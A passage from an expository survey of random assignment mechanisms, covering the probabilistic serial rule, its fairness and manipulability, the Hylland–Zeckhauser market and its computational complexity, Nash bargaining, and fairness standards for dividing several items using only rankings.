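The calculation is fast because a computer only has to find when the next item will run out, which it does at most once per item. *Strategic aspects of the probabilistic serial rule for the allocation of goods* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) gives a running time on the order of n·m steps for n agents and m items, or about a million steps for 1,000 of each.

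### Why nobody envies another agent's chances

The matrix is SD envy-free. For any agent i and any k, let t be the time at which the last of i's top k items runs out. Until then, i eats only these items, so it eats exactly t units of them. Any other agent has eaten at most t units in total by then, and none of i's top k items is left to eat later. So i is at least as likely as any other agent to get one of i's top k items. In the running example, a and b are both gone after 3/4 of an hour, so A's chance of getting one of them is 3/4, and B's cannot be higher.

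The matrix is therefore also SD proportional. The n agents' chances of getting one of agent i's top k items add up to k, and i's chance is the largest, so it is at least k/n.

### Why the chances are ordinally efficient

We can test any probability matrix for ordinal efficiency by drawing an arrow from item x to item y whenever some agent prefers x to y but has a positive chance of y. If the arrows form a cycle, the matrix is not ordinally efficient, because for each arrow in the cycle, such an agent can trade a small chance of y for an equal chance of x.

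Conversely, if some other matrix is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, there must be a ring. Some agent has a higher chance of some item x₁ in the new matrix. Since its new share is at least as good as its old one, its chance of getting x₁ or something better has risen. Its chance of some item x₂ that it likes less must therefore have fallen, so there is an arrow from x₁ to x₂. Another agent now has a higher chance of x₂, and the same reasoning gives an arrow from x₂ to some x₃. There are finitely many items, so the arrows eventually form a ring.

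The probabilistic serial rule never produces a ring. An arrow from x to y means that some agent ate y although it preferred x, so x had already run out when that agent started eating y. In a ring, each item would have to run out before the next one, and therefore before itself, which is impossible.

RSD can produce a ring. In the earlier example with four agents, agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d, while agents 3 and 4 rank b > a > d > c. Under RSD, agent 1 has some chance of b but prefers a, while agent 3 has some chance of a but prefers b. The probabilistic serial rule instead gives every agent a 1/2 chance of its first choice and a 1/2 chance of its third. Compared with RSD, each agent exchanges a 1/12 chance of its second choice for its first, and a 1/12 chance of its last choice for its third. All four agents are better off, whatever values underlie their rankings.

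Lo and Wilson point out in *Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms* that a standard search for cycles can quickly check whether a matrix is ordinally efficient. Ex post efficiency is a weaker property, but testing for it is NP-complete.

The efficiency proof works for any eating speeds, and the rule needs equal speeds only to prevent envy. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that every ordinally efficient matrix results from some choice of eating speeds. Serial dictatorship is an extreme case, in which each agent eats a whole item before the next agent starts.

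Other rules may be both ordinally efficient and SD envy-free. In *Probabilistic assignment of objects* (2012), Bogomolnaia and Heo proved that the probabilistic serial rule is the only one that also satisfies bounded invariance. Under this condition, an agent who changes only its ranking below some item cannot affect anyone's chance of receiving that item.

The rule does less well by some other standards. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) considers agents who prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better item. By this standard, another matrix can be better than the rule's, and some agents can be twice as likely to do better under it as to do worse. In some instances, no SD envy-free lottery is popular, so a majority may prefer another lottery to the rule's. Lo and Wilson compared several rules on small instances and on random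 ones with up to 50 agents, scoring each item by its rank. The probabilistic serial rule did best on fairness and efficiency, but the average total score was higher under a procedure that runs top trading cycles after a version of Yankee Swap, a party game in which players can take each other's presents.

### Turning the chances into a lottery

The planner cannot draw each agent's item separately, because two agents might then get the same one. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees a lottery over complete assignments with the right chances, and a simple procedure finds one:

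1. Find an assignment that uses only positive entries of the matrix.
2. Include it in the lottery with a probability equal to the smallest of the entries it uses.
3. Subtract that probability from each of those entries, and repeat until every entry is zero.

The first step always succeeds. Any k agents have as much total probability left as any k items, so they have positive chances of at least k items between them. Hall's theorem then implies that each agent can get a different item that they have a positive chance of getting. Each round turns at least one more entry into a zero, so there are at most n² rounds.

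In the running example, the procedure can start by giving a to A, b to B and c to C. The smallest entry is 1/2, and subtracting it leaves A and B with a 1/4 chance each of b and c, and C with a 1/2 chance of a. The full lottery is:

| Probability | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | a | b | c |
| 1/4 | b | c | a |
| 1/4 | c | b | a |

The planner can carry this out with two coin tosses. RSD uses the same three assignments, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3.

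Applying this procedure to RSD's matrix can produce inefficient assignments, as in the earlier four-agent example. This cannot happen with an ordinally efficient matrix, because the items in any assignment's trading cycle would form a ring of arrows in the matrix. The planner can therefore use any lottery that fits the matrix. Agents may still envy each other after the draw. In the third assignment above, A gets its last choice and envies both of the others.

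### When agents are indifferent between items

When an agent's ranking has ties, it is not always clear which item the agent should eat. Suppose B, in the running example, likes a and b equally. If B starts on a, it uses up an item that A and C both rank first, although b would suit B just as well.

*A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) solves this by leaving open which of its favourites an agent is eating. Its algorithm finds the group of agents whose favourites will run out first. For example, three agents with only two favourites between them can each eat for at most 2/3 of an hour. To find this group, the algorithm treats probability as a flow from agents to items, each of which can take in one unit, and uses standard methods to compute how much every agent can eat before some group runs short. It then divides that group's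 favourites among its members. The other agents keep a claim on their own remaining favourites for the amount they have eaten so far.

When B likes a and b equally, A and C are the first to run out of favourites, after half an hour, because each has only a. They get half of it each, so B's first half unit must come from b. A then joins B in eating b, and the final matrix is the same as for strict rankings.

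The extended rule still runs in polynomial time and remains ordinally efficient and SD envy-free. However, an agent can now gain by lying, whatever values it places on the items. If B claims to rank a > b > c, all three agents start on a. B ends up with a 1/3 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/6 chance of c, so its chance of getting a favourite rises from 3/4 to 5/6. Katta and Sethuraman show that every ordinally efficient and SD envy-free rule gives B these same chances, both when it tells the truth and when it lies, so no such rule can prevent B from gaining by this lie.

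However, if each agent only divides the items into acceptable and unacceptable ones, the method is strategyproof, even against groups of agents who lie together.

### Why the rule is not strategyproof

With strict rankings and no more items than agents, no lie gives an agent a share that is better under all the values that fit its ranking. But a lie may still be better under its actual values. Suppose B ranks b > a > c, as in the original example, and again claims to rank a > b > c. Nobody else starts on b, so B can eat some of a first and come back to b later:

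| B's report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: b > a > c | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Lie: a > b > c | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If c is worth nothing to B, the lie pays whenever a is worth more than three quarters as much as b.

B's lie lowers C's chance of a from 1/2 to 1/3. The new matrix is also no longer ordinally efficient under the true rankings, because A and B would both gain by exchanging A's chance of b for B's chance of a.

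Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no rule for four or more agents combines ordinal efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals. A short proof uses Ben Zaquen and Holzman's result that, with four agents and four items, RSD is the only rule that combines ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals. Every ordinally efficient rule is ex post efficient, so a rule with all three of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's properties would have to be RSD, which is not ordinally efficient in the four-agent example. For more agents, suppose each additional agent has a different favourite item, which the original agents all rank below the original four items. An ordinally efficient rule must give the additional agents their favourites, which leaves the same four-agent problem. With three agents, RSD is ordinally efficient and so has all three properties.

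The impossibility remains even under a weaker condition than strategyproofness, according to a result by Chun and Yun described in *On Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (2025). The condition requires only that an agent cannot change its total chance of getting one of its top k items if its report keeps the same k items on top. B's lie violates even this condition, since it only swaps B's top two items but raises B's total chance of getting one of them.

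Nesterov (2014), in *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment*, showed that no strategyproof rule is both ex post efficient and SD envy-free. Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, went further and showed that with three or more agents, a strategyproof and envy-free rule cannot even guarantee that all agents get their favourite items when these are all different.

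A planner who insists on strategyproofness may therefore have to settle for something like RSD. Basteck and Ehlers (2025) proved in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* that, with equal numbers of agents and items, no strategyproof and boundedly invariant rule is better than RSD for some agents and at least as good for all.

### How hard it is to find the best lie

In *Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) studied how hard it is for an agent to find its best report when it knows everyone else's. They found that the difficulty depends on how the agent compares shares.

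| How the agent compares shares | Finding its best report |
|---|---|
| Lexicographically | Polynomial, on the order of n·m³ steps |
| By expected value, with two agents | Linear time |
| By expected value, with any number of agents | NP-hard |

An agent that compares shares lexicographically prefers whichever lottery gives it the higher chance of its favourite item. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of its second choice, and so on. If there are no more items than agents, such an agent does best by reporting its true ranking. For example, B's lie lowers its chance of b, so B would not lie if it compared shares this way.

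With more items than agents, even a lexicographic agent may want to lie. Suppose agent 1 ranks a > b > c > d and agent 2 ranks b > c > a > d. If both are honest, agent 1 gets all of a and half each of c and d. If agent 1 instead claims to prefer b to a, it gets half of b and then still gets all of a, because agent 2 eats c before a. The two agents then split d. Agent 1 has swapped half of c for half of b, which is better for it under any values consistent with its true ranking.

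The two-agent case is easy because each agent always gets all, half or none of an item. Aziz and colleagues cut every item in half and let the agents take turns picking a half. This gives the same result as eating, and a fast algorithm for finding the best way to pick already existed.

For any number of agents, the hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. For each variable, the lying agent chooses which of two almost equally valued items to eat first, and this order represents setting the variable to true or false. The order also determines which of the other agents get ahead by 1/9 of an hour. At the end, the lying agent eats a prize item, and the others join in when they have finished the items for their clauses. If every clause is true, the lying agent can get at least 25/27 of the prize, or about 92.6 percent. If some clause is false, three agents arrive early and the lying agent gets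 at most about 91.7 percent. Finding the best report therefore means solving the 3-SAT instance. The same reduction shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether the agent can gain by lying at all.

Predicting what happens if everyone lies is also hard. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own report. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) prove in *Equilibria Under the Probabilistic Serial Rule* that an equilibrium always exists, but that finding one is NP-hard and checking whether a given set of reports is one is coNP-complete. Agents who keep switching to their best reports may never reach an equilibrium, and in an example with two agents and five items, their reports repeat in a cycle.

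### Whether the difficulty protects the rule

Aziz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may deter agents from lying. The hardness result holds even when the agent knows all the other reports, which in practice it would usually have to guess. An agent that knows nothing about the others and wants the best worst-case outcome should be honest, because the worst case is that everyone shares its ranking, and lying cannot help it then. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Wang, Wei and Zhang, 2020) cites a laboratory experiment by Hugh-Jones and colleagues in which people did not manipulate the rule optimally.

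But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many profitable lies are easy to find. B only had to notice that nobody else was going for b. With eight items, a computer can try all 40,320 possible rankings. In the 2014 experiments, Aziz and colleagues searched for profitable lies in 1,000 random instances for each combination of up to eight agents and eight items. The share of instances in which some agent could gain rose with the number of items per agent, to about 99 percent. It was lower when the rankings were single-peaked.

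An agent can also gain from any lie that gets it a better result than the truth, even if it can't find the best lie, and a failed attempt can still harm other agents. If only some participants have the software and information to find good lies, the difficulty of finding them gives those participants an advantage over the others.

A better protection is that agents can gain only a limited amount by lying. Wang and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many agents as items, no lie can raise an agent's expected value by more than half. They first show that the worst case is an agent who values some items about equally and the rest at almost nothing. Its value is then roughly the time until the items it likes run out. If that time is at least 2/3 of an hour, the bound follows immediately, because no agent can eat for more than an hour, which is 1.5 times as long. For shorter times,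 they compare the honest outcome with what would happen if the agent stopped eating for a while and left the items to the others. In the running example, B can gain at most about 11 percent, which happens when a and b are worth almost the same to it.

The bound is weaker when there may be more items than agents. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single agent can then at most double its value by lying. It also shows that a group of c agents who lie together can multiply each member's value by up to almost c + 1.

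Lying does not necessarily reduce the agents' total value either. In their experiments, Aziz and colleagues checked every combination of reports for up to four agents, in 300 instances of each kind. Most equilibria gave the agents the same total value as honest reports. The largest increase was under 23 percent and the largest decrease under 18 percent.

In large markets, agents no longer have a reason to lie. According to Wang and colleagues, Che and Kojima proved that the probabilistic serial rule and RSD become equivalent as the number of copies of each item grows. A university with hundreds of identical rooms in each residence hall therefore has little reason to worry that students will misreport their preferences under the probabilistic serial rule, though it would also gain little by switching to it from RSD.

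## The Hylland–Zeckhauser market: when agents report how much they want each item

In the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, agents report numerical values for the items, which show how strongly they prefer one item to another. The probabilistic serial rule uses only rankings, which lack this information. The market's lotteries are envy-free and more efficient than rankings alone allow, but they are much harder to compute.

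As before, there are as many items as agents, and every agent receives exactly one item.

### What rankings leave out

Chen and colleagues retell an example from Hylland and Zeckhauser's paper:

| Agent | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

All three agents rank a > b > c. A rule that uses only rankings and treats equals equally must therefore give each of them a 1/3 chance of every item. This has an expected value of 36⅔ for agents 1 and 2, and 60 for agent 3. Everyone does better if agent 3 gets b for certain and a coin toss decides which of agents 1 and 2 gets a and which gets c. The expected values rise to 50, 50 and 80.

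A lottery is efficient in expected utility if no other lottery raises one agent's expected value without lowering another's. This is stronger than ordinal efficiency. When all agents rank the items identically, the equal lottery may not be efficient in expected utility, but it is ordinally efficient, because one agent can get a stochastically better share only if another gets a worse one.

### How the market works

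Each agent starts with one token, which is worthless outside the market. Each item has a price, and an agent who pays a fraction of that price receives the item with that probability. Among the lotteries whose probabilities add up to one and that cost at most one token, each agent chooses the one with the highest expected value. If several are equally good, the agent takes the cheapest. The market is in equilibrium when the agents' choices add up to exactly one unit of each item. The planner calculates the equilibrium from the reported values, so nobody trades, and then draws an assignment in the same way as from a probabilistic serial matrix.

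In the example, the prices can be 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. Agents 1 and 2 each spend their token on half of a and take half of c for free. Each could have bought all of b instead, but values it at only 10. Agent 3 buys all of b, which it values at 80, rather than half of a, which it values at 50.

The planner never has to compare a value of 80 reported by one agent with a value of 80 reported by another. If an agent multiplies all its values by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to each, its choices stay the same.

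A market can have more than one equilibrium. In the example, the prices can also be 30/11 for a, 3/11 for b and 0 for c. Agent 3 then buys 8/27 of a and 19/27 of b, which is worth about 85.9 to it. Agents 1 and 2 get the same value per token from a and b, and can split the rest equally, but this is worth only 36⅔ to each of them. A planner might want the equilibrium with the highest total value. Chen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium guaranteed to achieve more than 175/176 of that total.

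### Why the result is envy-free and efficient

No agent envies another, because all agents have the same budget. Each could have bought any other agent's share but chose its own.

To see that the lottery is efficient, suppose another lottery were better for some agent and worse for none. Any agent who does better must get a new share that costs more than its budget of one token, or it would have bought a share that good already. Any agent who does equally well gets a new share that costs at least as much as its old one, because it chose the cheapest of its best options. The new shares therefore cost more in total than the old ones. This is impossible, because both lotteries hand out exactly one unit of every item, so the total cost of each is the sum of all the prices.

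This argument depends on agents choosing the cheapest of their best options. Suppose agent 1 likes a and b equally, agent 2 wants only a, and the prices are 2 for a and 0 for b. Agent 1 could take b for free, but if it spends its token on half of a instead, both agents get half of each item and the market clears. This is inefficient, because agent 1 could take all of b and leave all of a to agent 2.

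Hylland and Zeckhauser used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium always exists. An equilibrium is a fixed point of a procedure that raises an item's price when agents want more of it than there is and lowers the price when they want less. At a fixed point, the procedure leaves all prices and choices unchanged. Agents' choices can jump when prices change slightly, but at the price where an agent switches from one lottery to another, both are equally good for that agent, and so is every mixture of the two. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under these conditions, but it does not provide a fast way to find one.

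### When agents do not maximise expected value

People's choices between lotteries often don't fit any set of numerical values for the items. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* extends the market to agents with much more general preferences. An equilibrium still exists if, roughly, preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and an agent who likes two lotteries at least as much as a third also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the third.

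The equilibrium is still envy-free, for the same reason as before. It is also weakly efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better for every agent. If one were, each agent's new share would cost more than the agent's budget, and the total cost would again be too high.

Full efficiency can fail, however. In an example from the paper, each agent prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give it the better item. Agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c. Agent 3 prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c. In one equilibrium, the shares are:

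| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Agent 3 would be just as happy to get c for certain, and agents 1 and 2 could then split a and b equally and do better. But agent 3 would envy them. The paper proves that no lottery in this instance is both efficient and envy-free.

The problem comes from agent 3's inconsistent preferences between single items. If every agent has an ordinary ranking, with or without ties, and compares lotteries in this way, some lottery is both efficient and envy-free. Such a lottery depends only on the agents' rankings, but the proof that it exists again relies on Kakutani's theorem.

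### Exact prices can be irrational

Suppose an agent's favourite item is a, which costs p tokens, and its second choice is b, which costs q tokens, where p is above 1 and q is below 1. The agent cannot afford all of a, but would have money left after buying all of b. If it divides its probability between the two, its share x of a satisfies px + q(1 − x) = 1, so

x = (1 − q)/(p − q).

Now suppose one other agent wants only a, and so buys 1/p of it, and nobody else buys any. Demand for a equals supply when 1/p + (1 − q)/(p − q) = 1, which simplifies to p = 1 + √(1 − q). If b costs half a token, a costs 1 + √½ tokens, an irrational number of about 1.707.

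*Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (Vazirani and Yannakakis, 2021) gives an instance with four agents in which every equilibrium involves irrational numbers. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore not in PPAD, because every instance of a PPAD problem has a solution that a computer can write down exactly. The paper proves that the problem is instead in FIXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be read off the fixed points of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maxima and minima. PPAD corresponds to the special case in which the function never multiplies or divides one variable by another. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is the standard example of a FIXP-complete problem.

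Vazirani and Yannakakis conjectured that finding an exact market equilibrium is also FIXP-complete, and Liu and colleagues confirmed this. Their reduction starts from three-player games and represents the arithmetic through the budgets of agents who mix two items, as in the formula above. The problem is just as hard if the planner needs only the probabilities and not the prices.

Vazirani and Yannakakis also found a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where each agent has only two values, such as 1 for the items it likes and 0 for the rest. Such an agent values all the items it likes equally, so it chooses the cheapest of them. It buys all of that item if the price p is at most 1, and otherwise buys 1/p of it and fills up with a free item. For example, if three agents like only a and b, and c is the only other item, then a and b cost 3/2 each, and every agent gets a 2/3 chance of an item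 it likes.

### Approximate equilibria

In practice, a planner may accept an approximate equilibrium. The usual definition scales each agent's values to lie between 0 and 1 and allows an error ε. Every agent must still receive a total probability of one, and the agents together must receive all of every item. But an agent may spend up to 1 + ε tokens, and its expected value may be up to ε below the best it could get for one token. The prices need not be close to those of any exact equilibrium.

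The cheapest item must also have a price of 0. Because each agent's probabilities add up to one, moving all prices towards 1 by the same proportion does not change which lotteries an agent can afford with one token. Without this condition, a planner could move the prices so close to 1 that every lottery would cost less than 1 + ε, so the budget would no longer matter.

The table shows how the difficulty depends on the number of values and the permitted error, for n agents:

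| Values | Error | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two per agent | None | Polynomial |
| Any | None | FIXP-complete |
| Up to four per agent | 1/nᶜ, for any constant c > 0 | PPAD-complete |
| The same three for all agents | A small constant divided by n | PPAD-complete |
| The same three for all agents | Some small constant | PPAD-hard |
| Any | Slightly above 0.0755 | Polynomial |

Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is PPAD-hard with four values per agent. The hardness proof uses prices to represent numbers. Suppose two agents value item y at 1, item x at 1/19 and everything else at 0. If the prices of x and y add up to 2, each agent can spend their one token on half of x and half of y, and they have no better option as long as x costs at most 0.1. The price of x can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so it can represent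 a number between 0 and 1.

The reduction creates many such pairs and adds agents who buy from more than one of them. These agents push each price to the top of its range if the sum of the prices it depends on is small, and to the bottom if the sum is large. Finding numbers that satisfy all these conditions is a PPAD-hard problem called a threshold game.

In October 2026, Panageas, Shein and colleagues proved in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that three values are enough for PPAD-hardness. The values can be 0, 1 and any fixed fraction in between. With three values, agents may mix an expensive favourite with a cheaper second choice, which agents with two values never do. Liu and colleagues leave open whether exact equilibria are still FIXP-hard to find with three or four values.

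These proofs require errors that shrink as the market grows. With a constant error, each agent can waste a small part of its token on items it doesn't want, and in a large market this adds up to enough money to disrupt many parts of the reduction. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting from a more robust problem. Its input is a network of gates, each of which calculates a number between 0 and 1 from the outputs of other gates, possibly in loops. The task is to find numbers that are approximately right for all but a small fraction of the gates. The conjecture that this task is PPAD-hard is called PCP-for-PPAD, and Braverman and colleagues proved that it implies hardness for some constant error in the market. OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, so the hardness result is now unconditional.

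Braverman and colleagues also gave a proof that does not rely on the conjecture. It applies to markets where agents are not allowed to buy items that have a positive price but no value to them, a restriction that rules out most of the waste.

Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for any error above about 0.0755, improving on the error of 1/e, or about 0.37, in their earlier algorithm. The new guarantee also limits envy. Another agent's share costs at most 1 + ε tokens, so an agent can afford a mix of that share and a small amount of the free item. No agent therefore values another's share at more than 2ε above its own. For an error near 0.0755, that is about 15 percent of the difference between the agent's best and worst items. Nobody knows the smallest error that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve.

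### Whether the market or the goal is hard

A planner who wants an efficient and envy-free lottery may not need a market. In the three-agent example, suppose agent 3 gets a with probability t and b with probability 1 − t, while agents 1 and 2 divide the rest equally. The expected value is 80 + 20t for agent 3 and 50 − 45t for each of the others. This lottery is efficient and envy-free for every t from 0 to 8/27, but it is a market equilibrium only at the two ends of that range.

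Panageas and colleagues cite a proof by Thorben Tröbst and Vijay Vazirani that finding any exactly efficient and envy-free lottery, whether or not it comes from the market, is PPAD-complete. According to Braverman and colleagues, the proof shows that a fast method for finding such lotteries would also find market equilibria with an error that shrinks polynomially. The difficulty of finding approximate equilibria therefore comes from requiring efficiency and envy-freeness, and the market adds only the further difficulty of finding exact equilibria, which can require irrational numbers.

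The goal may be easier to reach if the planner tolerates a little envy and a little inefficiency. Suppose the lottery only has to keep each agent's envy to at most a small constant ε, and that no change that leaves everyone at least as well off can raise the agents' average value by ε or more. In June 2026, Braverman and colleagues asked whether finding such a lottery is still PPAD-hard.

### Nash bargaining

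Another option is to choose the lottery that maximises the product of the agents' expected values, an idea from John Nash's theory of bargaining. This lottery is efficient, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would increase the product. It is also much easier to compute. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the values' logarithms, which is a convex optimisation problem, so an algorithm that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

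In the three-agent example, Nash bargaining gives b to agent 3 and assigns the other two items by coin toss, just like the first market equilibrium. In other cases it creates envy. Suppose agent 1 values a at 1 and b at 0, while agent 2 values a at 1 and b at 1/2. If agent 1 gets a with probability x, the product of the expected values is x(1 − x/2), which is largest when x = 1. So agent 1 gets a for certain and agent 2 gets b, although agent 2 values a twice as much as b. Agent 2 loses a because it gets some value from b, while agent 1 gets none. The market would charge 2 for a and 0 for b, and give each agent a half chance of each item.

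The envy in this example is as large as it can be. Tröbst and Vazirani proved that under Nash bargaining no agent values another's share at more than twice its own. Combining their result with algorithms by Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani gives a polynomial-time method for finding an exactly efficient lottery in which each agent values any other's share at no more than slightly above twice its own.

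Nash bargaining also depends on what counts as a value of zero. If we subtract 1/2 from both of agent 2's values, its preferences between lotteries stay the same, but Nash bargaining now gives each agent half of each item. The planner therefore has to choose a zero for each agent, such as the value of its worst item or of what it would have without an agreement.

### Why agents may misreport their values

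In the first market equilibrium of the three-agent example, agent 3 gets b, which it values at 80. If it claims to value b at only 40, it appears to prefer half of a at the old prices, so those prices no longer give an equilibrium. The only equilibrium prices left are those of the second equilibrium, where agent 3's share has a true value of about 85.9. The value of agents 1 and 2's shares falls from 50 to 36⅔ each.

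Agents can gain by lying under Nash bargaining too. In the two-agent example, agent 2 can claim that b is worthless to it. It then gets half of each item, which raises its true utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that, with three or more agents, no mechanism can be strategyproof, efficient in expected utility and fair to equals all at once, where fair to equals means that agents with identical values get the same expected value. RSD is not efficient in expected utility, since all three agents in the example prefer the first market equilibrium to the equal lottery that RSD gives them. Serial dictatorship in a fixed order is not fair to equals.

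The conflict matters less in markets with many agents. Chen and colleagues cite a result by He, Miralles, Pycia and Yan that agents in such markets have almost no reason to lie. Each agent has little influence on the prices, and at fixed prices an honest report gets it the best lottery within its budget.

The number of agents also matters less for computation when there are few types of item. Panageas and colleagues cite algorithms by Alaei, Jalaly Khalilabadi and Tardos that find exact equilibria in polynomial time when the number of item types or agent types is fixed. A university placing 1,000 students in three residence halls has only three types of item if the students don't care which room they get within a hall.

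## Several items per agent when only rankings are known

The Hylland–Zeckhauser market works only if agents can put numbers on the items. When each agent receives several items, even ranking the possible bundles can be impractical, because 20 items form more than a million bundles. A planner can instead ask agents to rank single items, but such a ranking does not show which of two bundles an agent prefers in many cases. An heir who ranks a house above a car and the car above a piano may or may not prefer the house to the car and the piano together.

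The planner must hand out every item here, since giving nobody anything would otherwise count as envy-free. An agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items in it, but the planner sees only each agent's ranking of individual items, which is strict unless stated otherwise.

### A cautious and a permissive comparison

An agent can test whether its bundle stochastically dominates another by pairing items. If it can pair each item in the other bundle with a different item of its own that it likes at least as much, its bundle is worth at least as much as the other under all compatible values, meaning all values that fit its ranking.

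The first four-item example passes this test. With the items renamed, agent 1 ranks a > b > c > d and agent 2 ranks b > a > d > c. The allocation that gives {a, c} to agent 1 and {b, d} to agent 2 is SD envy-free.

Now suppose both agents rank a > b > c > d. Agent 2 then envies agent 1 under all values compatible with this ranking, because a is better than b and c is better than d. No other assignment is SD envy-free either, since whichever agent does not get a may value it more than the other three items combined.

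A more permissive standard requires only that each agent envies nobody under some set of values consistent with its ranking. Giving {a, d} to agent 1 and {b, c} to agent 2 meets this standard. If agent 1 values a, b, c and d at 10, 4, 3 and 0, it prefers its own bundle by 10 to 7. If agent 2 values them at 10, 6, 5 and 0, it prefers its own by 11 to 10. But agent 1 would envy agent 2 if it had the same values as agent 2, and the planner cannot rule this out from the rankings.

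Checking whether a given assignment is SD envy-free is easy. *Verification of Stochastic Dominance Envy-Freeness in Time Proportional to Input Size* (Choi, 2026) gives a method that goes down each agent's ranking once, counting how many of the items so far each agent holds. The assignment fails if another agent's count ever exceeds that of the agent whose ranking is being read. Each item raises only its holder's count, so at most one comparison is needed per item, and the whole check takes on the order of n·m steps for n agents and m items. Comparing every pair of agents separately takes on the order of n²·m.

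Choi's method also checks a weaker standard, under which an agent may ignore one item in each bundle it compares with its own. The planner can always meet this standard by having the agents take turns picking one item, in the same order each round. An agent's first pick comes before anyone else's second, its second before anyone else's third, and so on. It can therefore pair every item in another agent's bundle, except the first one picked, with a better item of its own.

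### Five standards of fairness

Aziz and colleagues compare five standards, which differ in whether they look at other agents' bundles or at a fixed share, and in how they treat the unknown values:

| Standard | What must hold for every agent |
|---|---|
| SD envy-free | Under all compatible values, it envies nobody |
| SD proportional | Under all compatible values, its bundle is worth at least 1/n of all the items |
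| Possibly envy-free | Under some compatible values, it envies nobody |
| Possibly proportional | Under some compatible values, its bundle is worth at least 1/n of all the items |
| Weakly SD envy-free | For each other agent, there are compatible values under which it does not envy that agent |

An SD envy-free assignment meets all five standards, because envy-freeness implies proportionality when the planner hands out every item. For the same reason, possible envy-freeness implies possible proportionality. With two agents, proportionality also implies envy-freeness, because an agent with at least half of the total value cannot envy the other. The five standards therefore reduce to two with two agents, one cautious and one permissive.

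With three agents, an assignment can be SD proportional and still leave one agent certain to envy another. Suppose agent 1 likes a, b and c equally, likes d, e and f equally, and prefers each of the first three to each of the last three. The other two agents are indifferent among all six items. If agent 1 gets a and d, agent 2 gets b and c, and agent 3 gets e and f, each agent values its own items at exactly a third of the total. But agent 1 is certain to envy agent 2, who has two of agent 1's favourites.

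Weak SD envy-freeness allows an agent to use different values for different comparisons, so it can hold even when no single set of values avoids all envy. Suppose there are four copies of item A, six of B, and one each of C and D. Agent 1 ranks A > B > C > D and gets one of each, agent 2 gets the other three As, and agent 3 gets the other five Bs. Agent 1 must value an A at less than one and a half Bs to avoid envying agent 2, but at more than two Bs to avoid envying agent 3.

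The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a fair assignment exists.

| Standard | Strict rankings | Rankings with ties |
|---|---|---|
| SD envy-free | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| SD proportional | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Possibly envy-free | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Weakly SD envy-free | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Possibly proportional | Polynomial | NP-complete, but polynomial for any fixed number of agents |

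With two agents, all five questions are easy, even with ties. Aziz and colleagues left open how hard it is to find an SD envy-free assignment when the number of agents is fixed at more than two.

### Finding a proportional assignment by matching

With strict rankings, an assignment of m items to n agents is SD proportional if each agent gets at least k/n of its top k items for every k. Each agent must therefore get its favourite item, a second item from its top n + 1, a third from its top 2n + 1, and so on. When k = m, the condition requires every agent to get at least m/n items. Since there are only m items, each agent must get exactly m/n, so m must be a multiple of n.

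We can turn this into a matching problem by giving each agent m/n slots, where the jth slot accepts only the agent's top (j − 1)n + 1 items. An SD proportional assignment exists exactly when a matching can fill every slot with a different item. With three agents and six items, for example:

| Agent | Ranking | First slot accepts | Second slot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d > e > f | a | a, b, c, d |
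| 2 | b > a > c > d > e > f | b | a, b, c, d |
| 3 | e > f > a > b > c > d | e | a, b, e, f |

Items a, b and e fill the first slots, so agent 3's second item must be f. Agents 1 and 2 divide c and d. If agent 1 gets c and agent 2 gets d, the assignment is SD proportional, but agent 2 may envy agent 1, who holds two of agent 2's top three items. If they swap c and d, agent 1 may envy agent 2 for the same reason. These are the only SD proportional assignments, so no assignment is SD envy-free.

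This is a simplified version of Aziz and colleagues' algorithm, which also handles ties. With ties, a slot accepts whole groups of equally ranked items, from the top down, until it accepts at least (j − 1)n + 1 items. Pruhs and Woeginger had already solved the problem for strict rankings. The algorithm also works if some agents are entitled to more than others, as heirs may be, because each agent's target can be its own share instead of 1/n.

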